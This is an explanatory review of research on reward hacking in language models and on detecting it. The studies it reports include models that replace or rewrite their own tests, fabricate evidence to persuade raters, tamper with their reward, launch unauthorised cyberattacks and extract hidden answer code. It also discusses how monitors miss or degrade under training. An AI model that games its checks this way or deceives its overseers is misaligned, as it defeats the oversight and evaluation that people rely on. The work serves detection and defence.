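Neither Skalse's nor Laidlaw's definition refers to the model's knowledge or intentions. Anthropic has described reward hacking as getting a high reward "despite violating the intent of a request", where the intent is that of the person making the request. The small storytelling model that filled its output with function words did not need to understand METEOR to do so, and a definition that required intent from the model would exclude this case, one of the clearest examples of exploitation.

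The argument for considering awareness is that it may affect what the model does elsewhere. According to *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, a model can come to hack a task by imitating examples, stumbling on a trick that training then reinforces, or carrying over a habit from other tasks. A model that has learned only to repeat "the" will probably do no more than that, but one that has learned to look for whatever satisfies the grader could behave badly in settings its developers never tested. Developers may not be able to tell from outputs alone which of these a model has learned. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the agent learned to run right instead of looking for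 the coin.

Early evidence that reward hacking spreads to other misbehaviour was mixed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers tested versions of o3-mini and GPT-4o that had learned to hack rewards. Both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that a model's developers don't want. However, the o3-mini version became more likely to sabotage oversight, while a comparison model trained without hacking became less likely to do so.

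Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack Anthropic's training tasks became misaligned on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They trained them on programming problems with three known ways to cheat. In one version, they described the cheats in the prompt and told the models not to use them. The models still learned to cheat in most runs, but the wider effects were inconsistent. In the four runs with the most serious examples, misaligned answers averaged 4.0% to 6.4% across six tests, and most of them came from a single test in each run.

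In another version, the models learned about the cheats from invented articles and blog posts. The average misalignment rate reached 12.8% in one run, with a rate of 65% on a test called Frame Colleague. A comparison model with the same training but no way to cheat also became slightly more misaligned, so it is unclear how much of this result came from hacking. In two of the other models, the articles alone increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning. When Golechha and colleagues combined the articles with the prompts, the largest model learned to cheat and became less misaligned.

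Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) found a more serious effect in a much larger experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, which trained a large Anthropic model on 80 tasks known to be hackable. In simulated tests with a clear grader, the model made unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its own reward, and its written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. The trained model appeared aligned where there was no clear grader or high-scoring way to misbehave. This supports the view that a model can learn to pursue scores in general, but it doesn't suggest that reward hacking makes a model hostile in every situation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that exploiting a metric can "spontaneously escalate" into deception and hidden intentions, though Golechha's results show that this often doesn't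 happen.

The best evidence that a hack's meaning matters comes from changing how the task presents it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduces the finding that reward hacking can lead to misalignment, and finds that inoculation prompting reduces this effect. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that using it isn't disobedience. Training the model on documents meant to change its beliefs about hacking did not work, even though its answers suggested that it had accepted those beliefs. What a model learns from hacking may therefore depend more on the task's instructions than on the beliefs the model states.

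Golechha and colleagues suggest another link with awareness. Their models more often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning when the KL penalty was stronger. They think such cheating may be closer to memorisation and therefore less likely to spread. This is still a guess, and one of their models was about equally misaligned with the penalty (4.3%) and without it (4.0%).

Golechha's models had learned about the cheats from the prompt or from the invented articles, but a summariser that pads its text to raise its METEOR score may have no information about how METEOR works. There may therefore be less reason to expect its padding to lead to wider misbehaviour, though these experiments didn't test that. A capable model is closer to the ones that did misbehave elsewhere if it works out from its prompt that a name detector will score its output and deliberately misspells a name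 to get past it.

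## Detecting exploitation by comparing scores and reading outputs

Developers can find out whether a model exploits a metric without knowing the model's intentions. They compare its training score with other measures, count simple features of its outputs, read a sample, and test the scorer. Each check can miss exploits that another would catch. Developers should choose the checks before training starts, so that they can't later pick whichever one makes the model look best.

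### Plot the training score against held-out checks

During training, developers regularly save a copy of the model and have each copy write outputs for the same few hundred new inputs. They score these outputs with the training metric and at least one held-out check, then plot the results. If the training score keeps rising while the check levels off or falls, the outputs from around that point need a closer look.

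Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL where developers can measure this split directly. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to follow instructions or answer health questions. A language model scored each answer against a list of criteria, and this "clean score" stood for true quality. The reward was the clean score, plus 0.5 if the answer had one irrelevant feature, such as a blessing or self-praise.

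The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. Exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. Features that often accompanied good answers early in training tended to spread sooner. Self-praise rarely accompanied good answers, and it took at least 460 steps to take hold on both tasks, so a pilot run of 300 steps would have missed it.

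These dates are less precise than they look. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which two measures both passed set thresholds: the gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. For one feature, a fixed layout, changing the thresholds moved the date from step 301 to step 443. The gap equals half the share of answers that earned the bonus, so the date marks when the feature became common, not when quality began to fall.

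Ordinary training has no clean score, and a held-out check has its own errors. When the two curves diverge, that doesn't show which measure is right, and the divergence may be noise. If 80% of 200 summaries pass an accuracy check, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way, so a fall to 77% could easily be chance.

### Choose checks that fail in different ways

A check is most useful if the tricks that raise the training score don't also raise the check's score. ROUGE-L and BLEU-1 both rose when the storytelling model trained on METEOR collapsed, because they reward the same common words as METEOR. The table lists checks that are less likely to share the faults of METEOR or a name detector.

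| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency with the article | Invented or altered facts | Omissions and wholesale copying |
| Questions about the article, answered from the summary | Missing or wrong facts | Errors that no question covers |
| Blind human preference | Awkward or unhelpful text | Errors that raters can't verify |
| An attacker stronger than the one in training | Clues that the training attacker overlooked | Clues that need local knowledge |
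| Usefulness of the filtered text | Deleted or distorted content | Details that still identify someone |

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) describes a common way to check a long article's summary for factual consistency. For each sentence of the summary, a program finds the most similar passages in the article, scores how well each one supports the sentence, and keeps the best score. The summary's score is the average of these best scores. Omitting the article's main finding therefore doesn't lower the score, and on a scale from 0 to 1, one false sentence in ten lowers it by at most 0.1.

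Questions can detect what a summary omits, but only if someone writes them from the article. Some automatic metrics generate their questions from the summary instead, so they test whether its statements are accurate but not whether anything is missing.

A privacy filter needs both of the checks listed for it. A stronger attacker may recover private information that the filter hid from the training attacker, as Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh reported, but a filter that deletes everything would defeat both attackers.

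A popular general benchmark is a poor substitute for a check on the task itself. In CHERRL, a model that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of following instructions, while a model trained without the bonus for self-praise scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general requests, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge may reward some of the same features as their bonuses did.

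Adding a second judge of the same kind may not help much either. When Gehrmann asked language models whether articles supported their summaries, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, but no language model he tested matched the human labels more than 74% of the time. The two probably share many errors.

### Can people serve as the check?

People who rate outputs without knowing which model wrote them can notice problems that nobody thought to make a metric check for. But they may approve a false statement if they can't verify it, and training could make such statements more convincing.

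*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training on a reward model that has learned from human judgements.) In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer and ten for each program, and did not know whether the model had gone through RLHF.

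| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general human preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Story questions, human judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose. In the story task, the trained models invented evidence or quoted it selectively. If ordinary RLHF has this effect, blind ratings can rise along with the training score while accuracy stays flat.

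Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that much of the effect may come from bugs in the training setup. They found that the code cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 each. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could not determine whether an answer was correct.

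Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version trained on general human preferences. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and asked the model to reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, while in the original setup accuracy had stayed near 50%.

Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design. They argued that human judges with limited time can't check a long text either, and that several widely used training tools also shorten long inputs. They had not prompted the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions these design choices, although it describes its training as standard practice.

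The critics are convincing about the story task. A model that lacks the information to answer correctly, and whose reward can't detect a correct answer, can improve its score only by sounding persuasive. But they go too far in claiming that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking in their simulations. When they shortened the stories again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. The change of model or prompt must therefore have mattered too.

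They also repaired only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human ratings. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but didn't retrain a model to measure the effect. The original study is still good evidence that raters with little time can be worse at judging a model after it has been trained. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens in well-built RLHF. The study's critics accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

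Developers who use human raters should give them the article and enough time to check the summary against it. They can also include some summaries with known errors to measure how many the raters catch.

### Track simple properties of the text

A program can cheaply measure several properties of every output:

- length in words
- repetition, such as the share of four-word phrases that occur more than once
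- vocabulary, the number of different words across all outputs
- copying, the share of a summary made up of long passages from the article
- deletion, the share of the original document that a filter has removed

Developers should compare these figures with those of the starting model and, for a summariser, with those of human-written summaries. In the story experiment, counting how often the model gave each answer would have exposed a problem. Chandna and colleagues found that their retrained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whichever story they were given. The model Wen's team started from already chose B in 88.5% of cases, so part of the problem existed before reinforcement learning.

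Length is often the easiest change to spot. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, rewarded a summariser for covering the main topics of several articles. In early trials, some summaries grew to five times the target length. They added this term to the reward:

length reward = exp(−|target length − actual length| / target length)

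A summary of the right length gets 1, and one five times the target length gets 0.018. But an empty summary gets 0.37, the same as one twice the target length. The term discourages very long summaries much more than very short ones, so developers who use it should still watch for summaries getting shorter.

A change in one of these figures is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove exploitation, since a summariser may improve by writing shorter summaries. Averages can also hide a problem, because the average length stays the same if half the summaries grow and the other half shrink by the same amount. A fluent summary with one wrong number looks normal on every measure in the list.

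### Read samples, especially those with high scores

Someone has to read the summaries beside the articles to find those that are fluent but false. If 1% of a model's outputs are exploits, the chance that 200 random samples contain none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 300 samples, it falls to about 5%.

As a rule of thumb, the number of samples needed to reduce the chance of finding no exploit to 5% is about three divided by the exploit rate, so an exploit that occurs in one output per thousand requires about 3,000 samples. This assumes that the reader recognises every exploit. If an exploit occurs in 1% of outputs and the reader recognises only half of the cases, the chance of finding none in 300 samples is 22%.

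Reading the highest-scoring outputs can be far more efficient than reading outputs chosen at random. Suppose a model writes 10,000 summaries, 100 of which are exploits, and 50 of those exploits are among the 200 highest-scoring summaries. A quarter of those 200 are then exploits, so a reader who picks 20 of them at random has about a 0.2% chance of finding no exploits.

This advantage disappears if the exploits' scores are distributed like those of other summaries. The top 200 summaries will then contain about two exploits, no more than a random sample of 200 would. A name detector can make the problem worse. It gives every note without a flagged name the same perfect privacy score, so sorting by that score can't separate a well-filtered note from one with a misspelled name that the detector missed.

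An exploit may also turn a very low score into an average one. For instance, a summariser might pad its text only when an article is too difficult for it. Developers can look for such cases by sorting outputs by how much they outscore the starting model on the same input, or by how much the training score and a held-out check disagree.

Developers can't tell from these targeted samples how common an exploit is, so they also need a random sample. It helps to include outputs from different stages of training. Wang and colleagues point out that a single answer may look fluent, and that the exploit becomes visible only when someone compares early and late outputs.

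### Test the scorer with edited texts

Developers can also test a scorer directly by editing texts whose quality they know. The table uses the reference "The council approved the new budget on Monday", the 2005 METEOR formula with exact matches, and the filtered note about the cardiologist.

| Edit | Effect on quality | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Add "never" before "approved" | The sentence becomes false | METEOR falls from 0.999 to 0.98 |
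| Shuffle the words so that no matched words stay together | The sentence becomes unreadable | METEOR falls from 0.999 to 0.5 |
| Rewrite it as "City leaders passed next year's spending plan" | The sentence stays true | METEOR falls from 0.999 to 0 |
| Change "a doctor in a small town" back to "the only cardiologist in Dunmore" | The note identifies her again | The detector still flags no names |

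METEOR gives the unreadable shuffled sentence a higher score than the harmless rewrite, which is accurate. Without the rewrite as a control, readers might take the drop in score for shuffled words as evidence that METEOR is good at recognising bad text.

Developers can run these tests before any training, so this step takes the fewest resources. But the tests may miss gaps that nobody thought to check, and may reveal gaps that a model never finds during training. Any real exploits that turn up later are therefore worth adding to the test texts.

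### Rule out false alarms

Checks can also flag good outputs. Mujahid and colleagues tested six factual consistency metrics on summaries of science fiction stories, legal judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways that should not make it less accurate, such as replacing words with synonyms, shortening the text or restating a claim as an equivalent negative ("the shop was open" becomes "the shop was not closed").

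All six metrics were sensitive to at least some of these edits. UniEval handled equivalent negations badly on all three kinds of text. AlignScore gave much lower scores to legal summaries after paraphrasing, negation or further shortening. MiniCheck was the steadiest, but it also had trouble with negations, especially in legal texts. Mujahid and colleagues used an automatic test to check that the edits preserved the meaning, but GPT-4o may still have introduced a few real errors.

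A summariser that has learned to write shorter summaries in its own words could therefore get a lower consistency score for that reason alone. Developers can estimate this effect by shortening and rewording accurate summaries and measuring how much the score changes.

Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms when exploits are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are exploits, and the check flags 90% of them along with 5% of the good outputs. It will flag 90 exploits and 495 good outputs, so only about 15% of the alarms are real. Tracking many measures adds more false alarms. If ten independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

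A control run helps separate exploitation from the ordinary effects of training. In CHERRL, the model trained on instructions without any bonus fell from 10.3 to 8.5 on Arena-Hard. Without this comparison, a developer might have attributed a similar fall in another model to exploitation. Developers should also check for bugs before concluding that a model has learned to exploit a metric, as the dispute over Wen's experiment illustrates.

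### Report results under each scoring rule

The way developers measure outputs sometimes decides whether training appears to have worked. For example, to mark a mathematics solution automatically, a program called an answer extractor first finds the final answer in the text. In 2026, a researcher compared three extractors while training a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 100 school mathematics questions. The lenient extractor accepted a solution if the right number appeared anywhere in it, another used the last number in the text, and a strict one read only the text inside the answer tags that the prompt had asked for.

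When the researcher trained the model with the lenient extractor as its reward, the result looked like progress or decline depending on the extractor used to score it. Accuracy rose from 38% to 50% by the lenient extractor, and from 26% to 34% when the last number was taken as the answer. But the share of solutions with answer tags fell from 39% to 6%, so the strict extractor could have marked at most 6% correct after training, compared with the 10% it marked correct before training in another run from the same starting model.

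Using the strict extractor as the reward created the opposite illusion. Accuracy by that measure rose from 10% to 27%, but the share of solutions with tags also rose from 42% to 89%. Among solutions with tags, the share that were correct rose only from about 24% to 30%, so most of the apparent gain came from the model using tags more often.

The last number was the most reliable of the three at identifying the model's real final answer, but it wasn't clearly the best reward. In a final test of 50 questions, the model trained on it got 32% right and the untrained model got 46%, a difference of seven questions from a single training run. That test always took the model's most probable next word. When the model chose its words partly at random, as it had in training, its accuracy rose from 26.5% to 32.5% over the same run.

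METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a similar problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

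| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as failure may understate what the model could have done honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

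Developers who find padded summaries in a summariser's output must also choose whether to keep them in the average, exclude them or count them as zero. Suppose 1,000 summaries have an average METEOR score of 0.40, and 100 of them are padded, with an average of 0.70. Excluding the padded summaries lowers the overall average to 0.37, and counting them as zero lowers it to 0.33. If the starting model scored 0.36, training appears to have helped clearly at 0.40, helped slightly at 0.37 and made the model worse at 0.33. The developers should report all three figures, along with the number of padded summaries and the rule they used to identify them.

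## Detecting exploitation with judges and model internals

A person can read a few hundred outputs, but a single training run can produce more than 50,000. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search for exploits. Some ask a second model to inspect each output, while others examine a model's activations as it processes a text. They have tested most of these methods on coding tasks or chat, not on summaries scored by METEOR or documents scored by a name detector.

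### Asking a judge whether an output earned its score

A language-model judge receives the task, the output and a description of what counts as cheating. It answers yes or no, or gives a suspicion score that developers compare with a threshold. It decides whether the output got its score legitimately, whereas a judge that supplies the reward rates the output's quality.

Such judges are convenient to test on coding problems because researchers can hold back a complete set of tests for each problem. A program that passes the tests used for its reward but fails the complete set didn't earn its score. In *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, researchers at Aether Research had many language models classify honest and cheating programs. They kept two as judges for their high scores: Haiku 3, with a ROC-AUC of 0.90, and Deepseek-chat, with 0.99. ROC-AUC is the probability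 that a judge rates a random cheating program as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. A judge picked without such a test may do much worse.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse in another coding experiment, where cost limited the researchers to one quick verdict per program. It classified 67% of programs correctly. Its accuracy rose to 84% when the researchers also counted as cheating any correct program that had tried to tamper with the tests, so some of its errors came from how they had defined cheating.

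Judging summaries looks harder, since none of the language models that Gehrmann tested matched the human labels more than 74% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so some of the models' apparent errors may be cases where people disagree too. A developer who used such a judge to find false summaries would still get many doubtful verdicts.

### Changing form and content separately

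*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) proposes a check in which a program edits an output in two ways and scores it again after each edit. One edit changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the formatting, and the other changes the content. If the score depends mostly on the formatting, it probably comes from a weakness in the evaluator. A further check confirms that the formatting edit didn't change the meaning.

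The table gives the results against human labels.

| Setting | Labelled cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models on four tasks | 1,200 | 74.2% | 78.6% |
| Reinforcement learning in 15 environments | 2,156 | 78.4% | 81.7% |

With these error rates, false alarms would obscure a rise in exploits. If half of the 1,200 language-model cases were exploits, the method wrongly flagged about 27% of the good ones. At that rate, if exploits went from 1% to 10% of outputs during training, the share of flagged outputs would rise only from 28% to 32%.

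The edits also have to suit the task. Formatting edits don't apply to a physics simulation, where an exploit may depend on a bug in the simulated physics. Tracking the correlation between the proxy and true quality carried over between the two settings without changes, but it requires some measure of true quality.

### Outliers in a reward model's representation

A neural reward model first turns a text into a list of numbers, its representation, and then computes a score from them. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained a reward model whose representation has to discard most of what is in the text. Training maximises:

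I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

Here X is the text, S the representation and Y people's choice between two answers. I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards the representation for predicting people's choices, and the second, weighted by β, penalizes it for keeping anything else.

The bottleneck should remove features unrelated to people's preferences, but it could keep a misleading feature, such as length, that predicts their choices in the training data.

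Miao and colleagues then noticed that exploits tended to be outliers in this representation. They asked GPT-4 to label a trained chat model's answers as exploits if the answers were excessively cautious, ignored the user's request, or contained a lot of repetitive or meaningless text. Most of the answers labelled as exploits lay far from the answers the model had given before reinforcement learning.

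To track this during training, they group the current answers into clusters and measure the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the starting model. They multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster and add up the results to get an index. If 200 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 100. If 20 of them move to a separate cluster at a distance of 10, the index becomes 180 × 0.5 + 20 × 10 = 290.

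This index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high when an ordinary reward model supplied the reward, but it stayed much lower when InfoRM did. The jump is good evidence that unusual answers had appeared, but only GPT-4's labels connect those answers to exploitation. The index also reacts with some delay, requires the model to answer extra test questions, and works only in InfoRM's representation. In other reward models, outliers were only weakly related to exploits.

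Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with a test of each answer. They measure how far its representation s lies from the average μ of the starting model's answers, using the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

The matrix Σ describes how much the starting model's answers vary in each direction, so a small departure from the average is a large distance in directions where they hardly vary. For example, if a representation consists of two independent numbers with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, a difference of 1 from the average is half a standard deviation on the first number and ten standard deviations on the second.

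The method flags an answer if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time among the starting model's answers, assuming they follow a bell curve. For two numbers, the cutoff is a squared distance of about 9.2, so the method flags the second answer (100) but not the first (0.25). The share of flagged answers measures how severe the exploitation is, though a share of about 1% is normal.

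In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, the answers that GPT-4 labelled as exploits had much larger distances than the others. The labels are again the weak point, because an exploit that GPT-4 failed to recognise would count as a normal answer even if its distance was large.

### Probes on the trained model

A probe examines the policy's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its next word. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, used probes on two small models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (3 billion). They trained both on programming problems and let the models change the function that tested their programs. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests.

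The models tried to cheat from the start by writing replacement tests, but their own programs couldn't pass them. After about ten steps, the models mostly went back to trying to solve the problems, but rarely succeeded. From about step 25 they cheated again, this time by replacing the tests with a line that printed a success message. A developer who looked only at steps 10 to 25 would have thought the problem had gone away.

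The models seem to have returned to cheating because they earned too few rewards for honest solutions. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama-3.2, which solved fewer, still relapsed. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models relapsed sooner.

To build the probe, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences about topics other than coding. In one pair, the first speaker closes support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, and the second fixes the underlying problem. They ran 60 of these pairs through the model, subtracted the average activations for the second sentences from those for the first, and called the result the "shortcut" direction. An answer's shortcut score is how far its activations point in that direction. They used the same method to build directions for deception and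 for awareness of being evaluated.

The three directions correctly sorted all 20 remaining pairs, but this was a fairly easy test because those sentences resemble the ones used to build the probes. More usefully, shortcut scores on the programs rose with the rate of cheating, and were clearly higher for cheating programs than for the rest. Deception scores rose only a little, and evaluation-awareness scores rose moderately in one model and hardly at all in the other. Training barely changed the directions, so a probe from the original model still worked later.

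### From code and chat to METEOR and name detectors

For code, researchers can measure a detector's errors because a complete set of tests provides the labels. Summaries and filtered notes have no equivalent. To measure a detector's errors on these, researchers would have to check a sample of summaries against their articles, or try to identify the people in a sample of notes.

A judge would need the source article to catch a false summary. To evaluate a privacy filter, it would have to check whether anyone could identify the person from the note, not just whether the note contains a name.

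Stress tests work poorly for METEOR because METEOR depends on wording by design. An accurate summary can lose its whole score when it is reworded, but may lose little when a one-word change makes it false. In a stress test, this pattern counts as a sign that the summary's score comes from form, so the test would flag honest summaries along with exploits.

The method works better with a name detector. A program can restore normal spelling and capital letters in a filtered note and run the detector again. If the detector now marks more names, the original score depended on their unusual form. A note about "the only cardiologist in Dunmore" would still pass the test, because correcting the spelling doesn't turn that phrase into a name.

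METEOR has no internal representation to search for outliers, so developers would have to train a separate reward model on people's choices between summaries and use it only as a monitor. InfoRM's results on summaries of Reddit posts make this plausible, although they come from using InfoRM as a reward, not as a detector. GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM-trained model's summaries to those from a model trained with an ordinary reward model in 70% of comparisons, and preferred the latter in 12%. Exploits would also have to look unusual for the monitor to catch them. Strings of function words probably would, but a fluent summary with one wrong figure might not.

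Probes work only if the model represents the exploit as something distinct. The coding models could change their own tests, which is close to what people mean by a shortcut. A summariser that has drifted towards common words may have no information about METEOR, so its activations may contain nothing that resembles taking a shortcut.

### Penalising flagged outputs or dropping them

Developers can also use a detector to prevent the exploit during training. The benchmark that Wu and Tang adapted for their coding task compared two ways of doing this on Qwen3-4B, using 992 programming problems. A bug let the model's program replace the function that tested it. The prompt named this function but didn't mention the bug.

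Before training, the model cheated in 0.09% of its answers. It found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps, and after 200 steps it cheated on about 79% of test problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem and replaced the tests anyway.

The researchers either took points away from flagged answers or dropped those answers from the update. They tried both remedies with four monitors: the complete set of tests, the same tests with random errors added, a probe, and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. They trained three models for each combination of remedy and monitor.

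| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Cheating when flagged answers lost points | Cheating when flagged answers were dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete tests | 100% | About 0% | 0.9% |
| Complete tests with errors | 90% | 15% on average; one run learned to cheat | Penalties worked better |
| Probe | 80% | 0% | One run learned to cheat |
| Judge | About 50% | No run above 20% | Two runs learned to cheat |

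Dropping answers worked less well because it only removes the reward for the cheating that the monitor catches. Suppose 10 of 16 answers cheat, the monitor catches nine of them, and the other six answers are honest failures. In this benchmark an honest failure earned 0.5 points for its format, and a successful cheat earned 3.5. GRPO pushes each answer up or down according to its distance from the average, so the pushes on all the cheating answers can be added up:

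- If the nine are dropped, the average of the rest is 0.93. The missed cheat is 2.57 above it, and nothing pushes the other way.
- If the nine lose 3 points each, the missed cheat is 2.81 above the average and the nine are 0.19 below it. The total is still positive, at 1.13.
- If the nine lose 4 points each, the total is −2.25, so training discourages cheating.

This leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the pushes but not their direction. The benchmark used the 3-point penalty, and the researchers attribute the failed run with the 90% monitor to that choice. A caught cheat got the same reward as an honest failure and a missed one got far more, so cheating earned more on average than failing honestly unless the monitor caught every case. With a 4-point penalty, cheating would earn less on average than failing honestly if the monitor caught more than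 75% of cases.

A heavier penalty also makes false alarms more harmful. If the monitor flagged a correct program by mistake, its score would fall from 3.5 points to −0.5, and the model would learn to avoid whatever it had done right. Models trained with less accurate monitors were worse at programming, and the correlation between monitor accuracy and performance was 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for dropping flagged answers. At the same monitor accuracy, models did about 2.3 percentage points better with dropping, probably because a model learns nothing from a wrongly dropped answer but learns something false from a wrongly penalised one.

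Even with perfect monitoring, the cheating rate was still 0.9% when the researchers only dropped flagged answers. The monitor didn't flag correct programs that also replaced the tests, so these programs still earned full marks and replacing tests kept becoming more common.

Wu and Tang based the penalty on the probe's reading. They calculated z, the number of standard deviations by which an answer's shortcut score exceeded the average for its group, and penalised only answers above the average. One version subtracted 2z from the reward. The other multiplied the reward by 1 − 2σ(z), where σ(z) rises from 0.5 towards 1 as z increases. They also tried removing the shortcut direction from the activations while the model wrote its answers. The table shows how often the trained models cheated on test problems when cheating was possible, and how many problems they solved when it wasn't.

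| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheated | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2: cheated | Llama-3.2: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction removed | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Subtracted penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplied penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No chance to cheat in training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

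The reward values help explain why multiplying worked best. For a successful cheat with z = 1, subtraction lowers the reward from 3.5 to 1.5, still above the 0.5 for a program that merely compiles, while multiplication lowers it to −1.6. At half strength, multiplication would leave a reward of 0.94, again above 0.5, and Phi-4-mini cheated 84% of the time at that setting.

According to the paper, the shortcut score used for the penalty comes from the last token of the prompt. That token comes before the answer, so every answer to the same problem would get the same score and none would be above average. The experiments presumably either used activations from the answers as well or compared answers to different problems, but anyone reproducing the result would need to know which.

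### When the detector becomes a proxy metric

A detector that affects the reward is itself a proxy metric. It flags fewer outputs when the model stops using the exploit, but also when the model uses it in a form the detector misses.

In the Qwen benchmark, monitors lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy over the runs in which the model learned to cheat. In the other runs, their accuracy fell only slightly or rose. There were too few runs to tell whether the training caused the loss, but a developer relying on the monitor would have had the least reliable readings in the runs where the model learned to cheat.

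InfoRM's successor has the same difficulty. Miao and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance to detect exploits and also subtract a multiple of it from the reward during training, so a low share of outliers mainly confirms that the penalty worked. GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence because they weren't used in training. With Llama2-7B on questions about helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the model trained with the penalty in 28% of cases and the one without it in 24%, with the rest tied. The gap was much larger on harmlessness, at 39% to 16%.

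Developers therefore have to keep at least one check out of training. They should still remeasure its accuracy on newly labelled outputs, because *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that a detector can become less accurate when the model is trained against a different one.

### Imperfect monitors that still helped

Training against an imperfect detector can work. In the Qwen benchmark, the model wrote at most three cheating answers out of 51,200 during each training run with the probe penalty. The probe was only 80% accurate, but it did better than the monitor with 90% accuracy. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect something that comes before cheating, such as an early step towards it.

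There is also a simpler explanation. Accuracy counts both missed exploits and false alarms, and these runs contained almost no exploits, so nearly all of the probe's errors must have been false alarms, on about a fifth of the honest answers. The monitor with random errors missed about one exploit in ten, which was enough to make cheating worthwhile under the 3-point penalty.

This explanation fits the judge less well. The judge wrongly flagged about half of the honest answers when cheating was rare, but it caught 85% to 95% of the exploits, roughly as many as the 90% monitor. None of the judge's three penalty runs learned to cheat on a large scale, but one of the 90% monitor's runs did. Across the whole benchmark, a monitor's accuracy had no statistically significant relationship with the amount of cheating. With three runs per combination, chance could easily determine which of two similar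 monitors looks better.

Monitoring was also easier because the model almost never cheated at first, so a penalty could discourage the few early attempts before cheating became common. A summariser trained on METEOR would use common words from the start, because even summaries that don't exploit the metric contain them, and a monitor would have to judge how many are too many.
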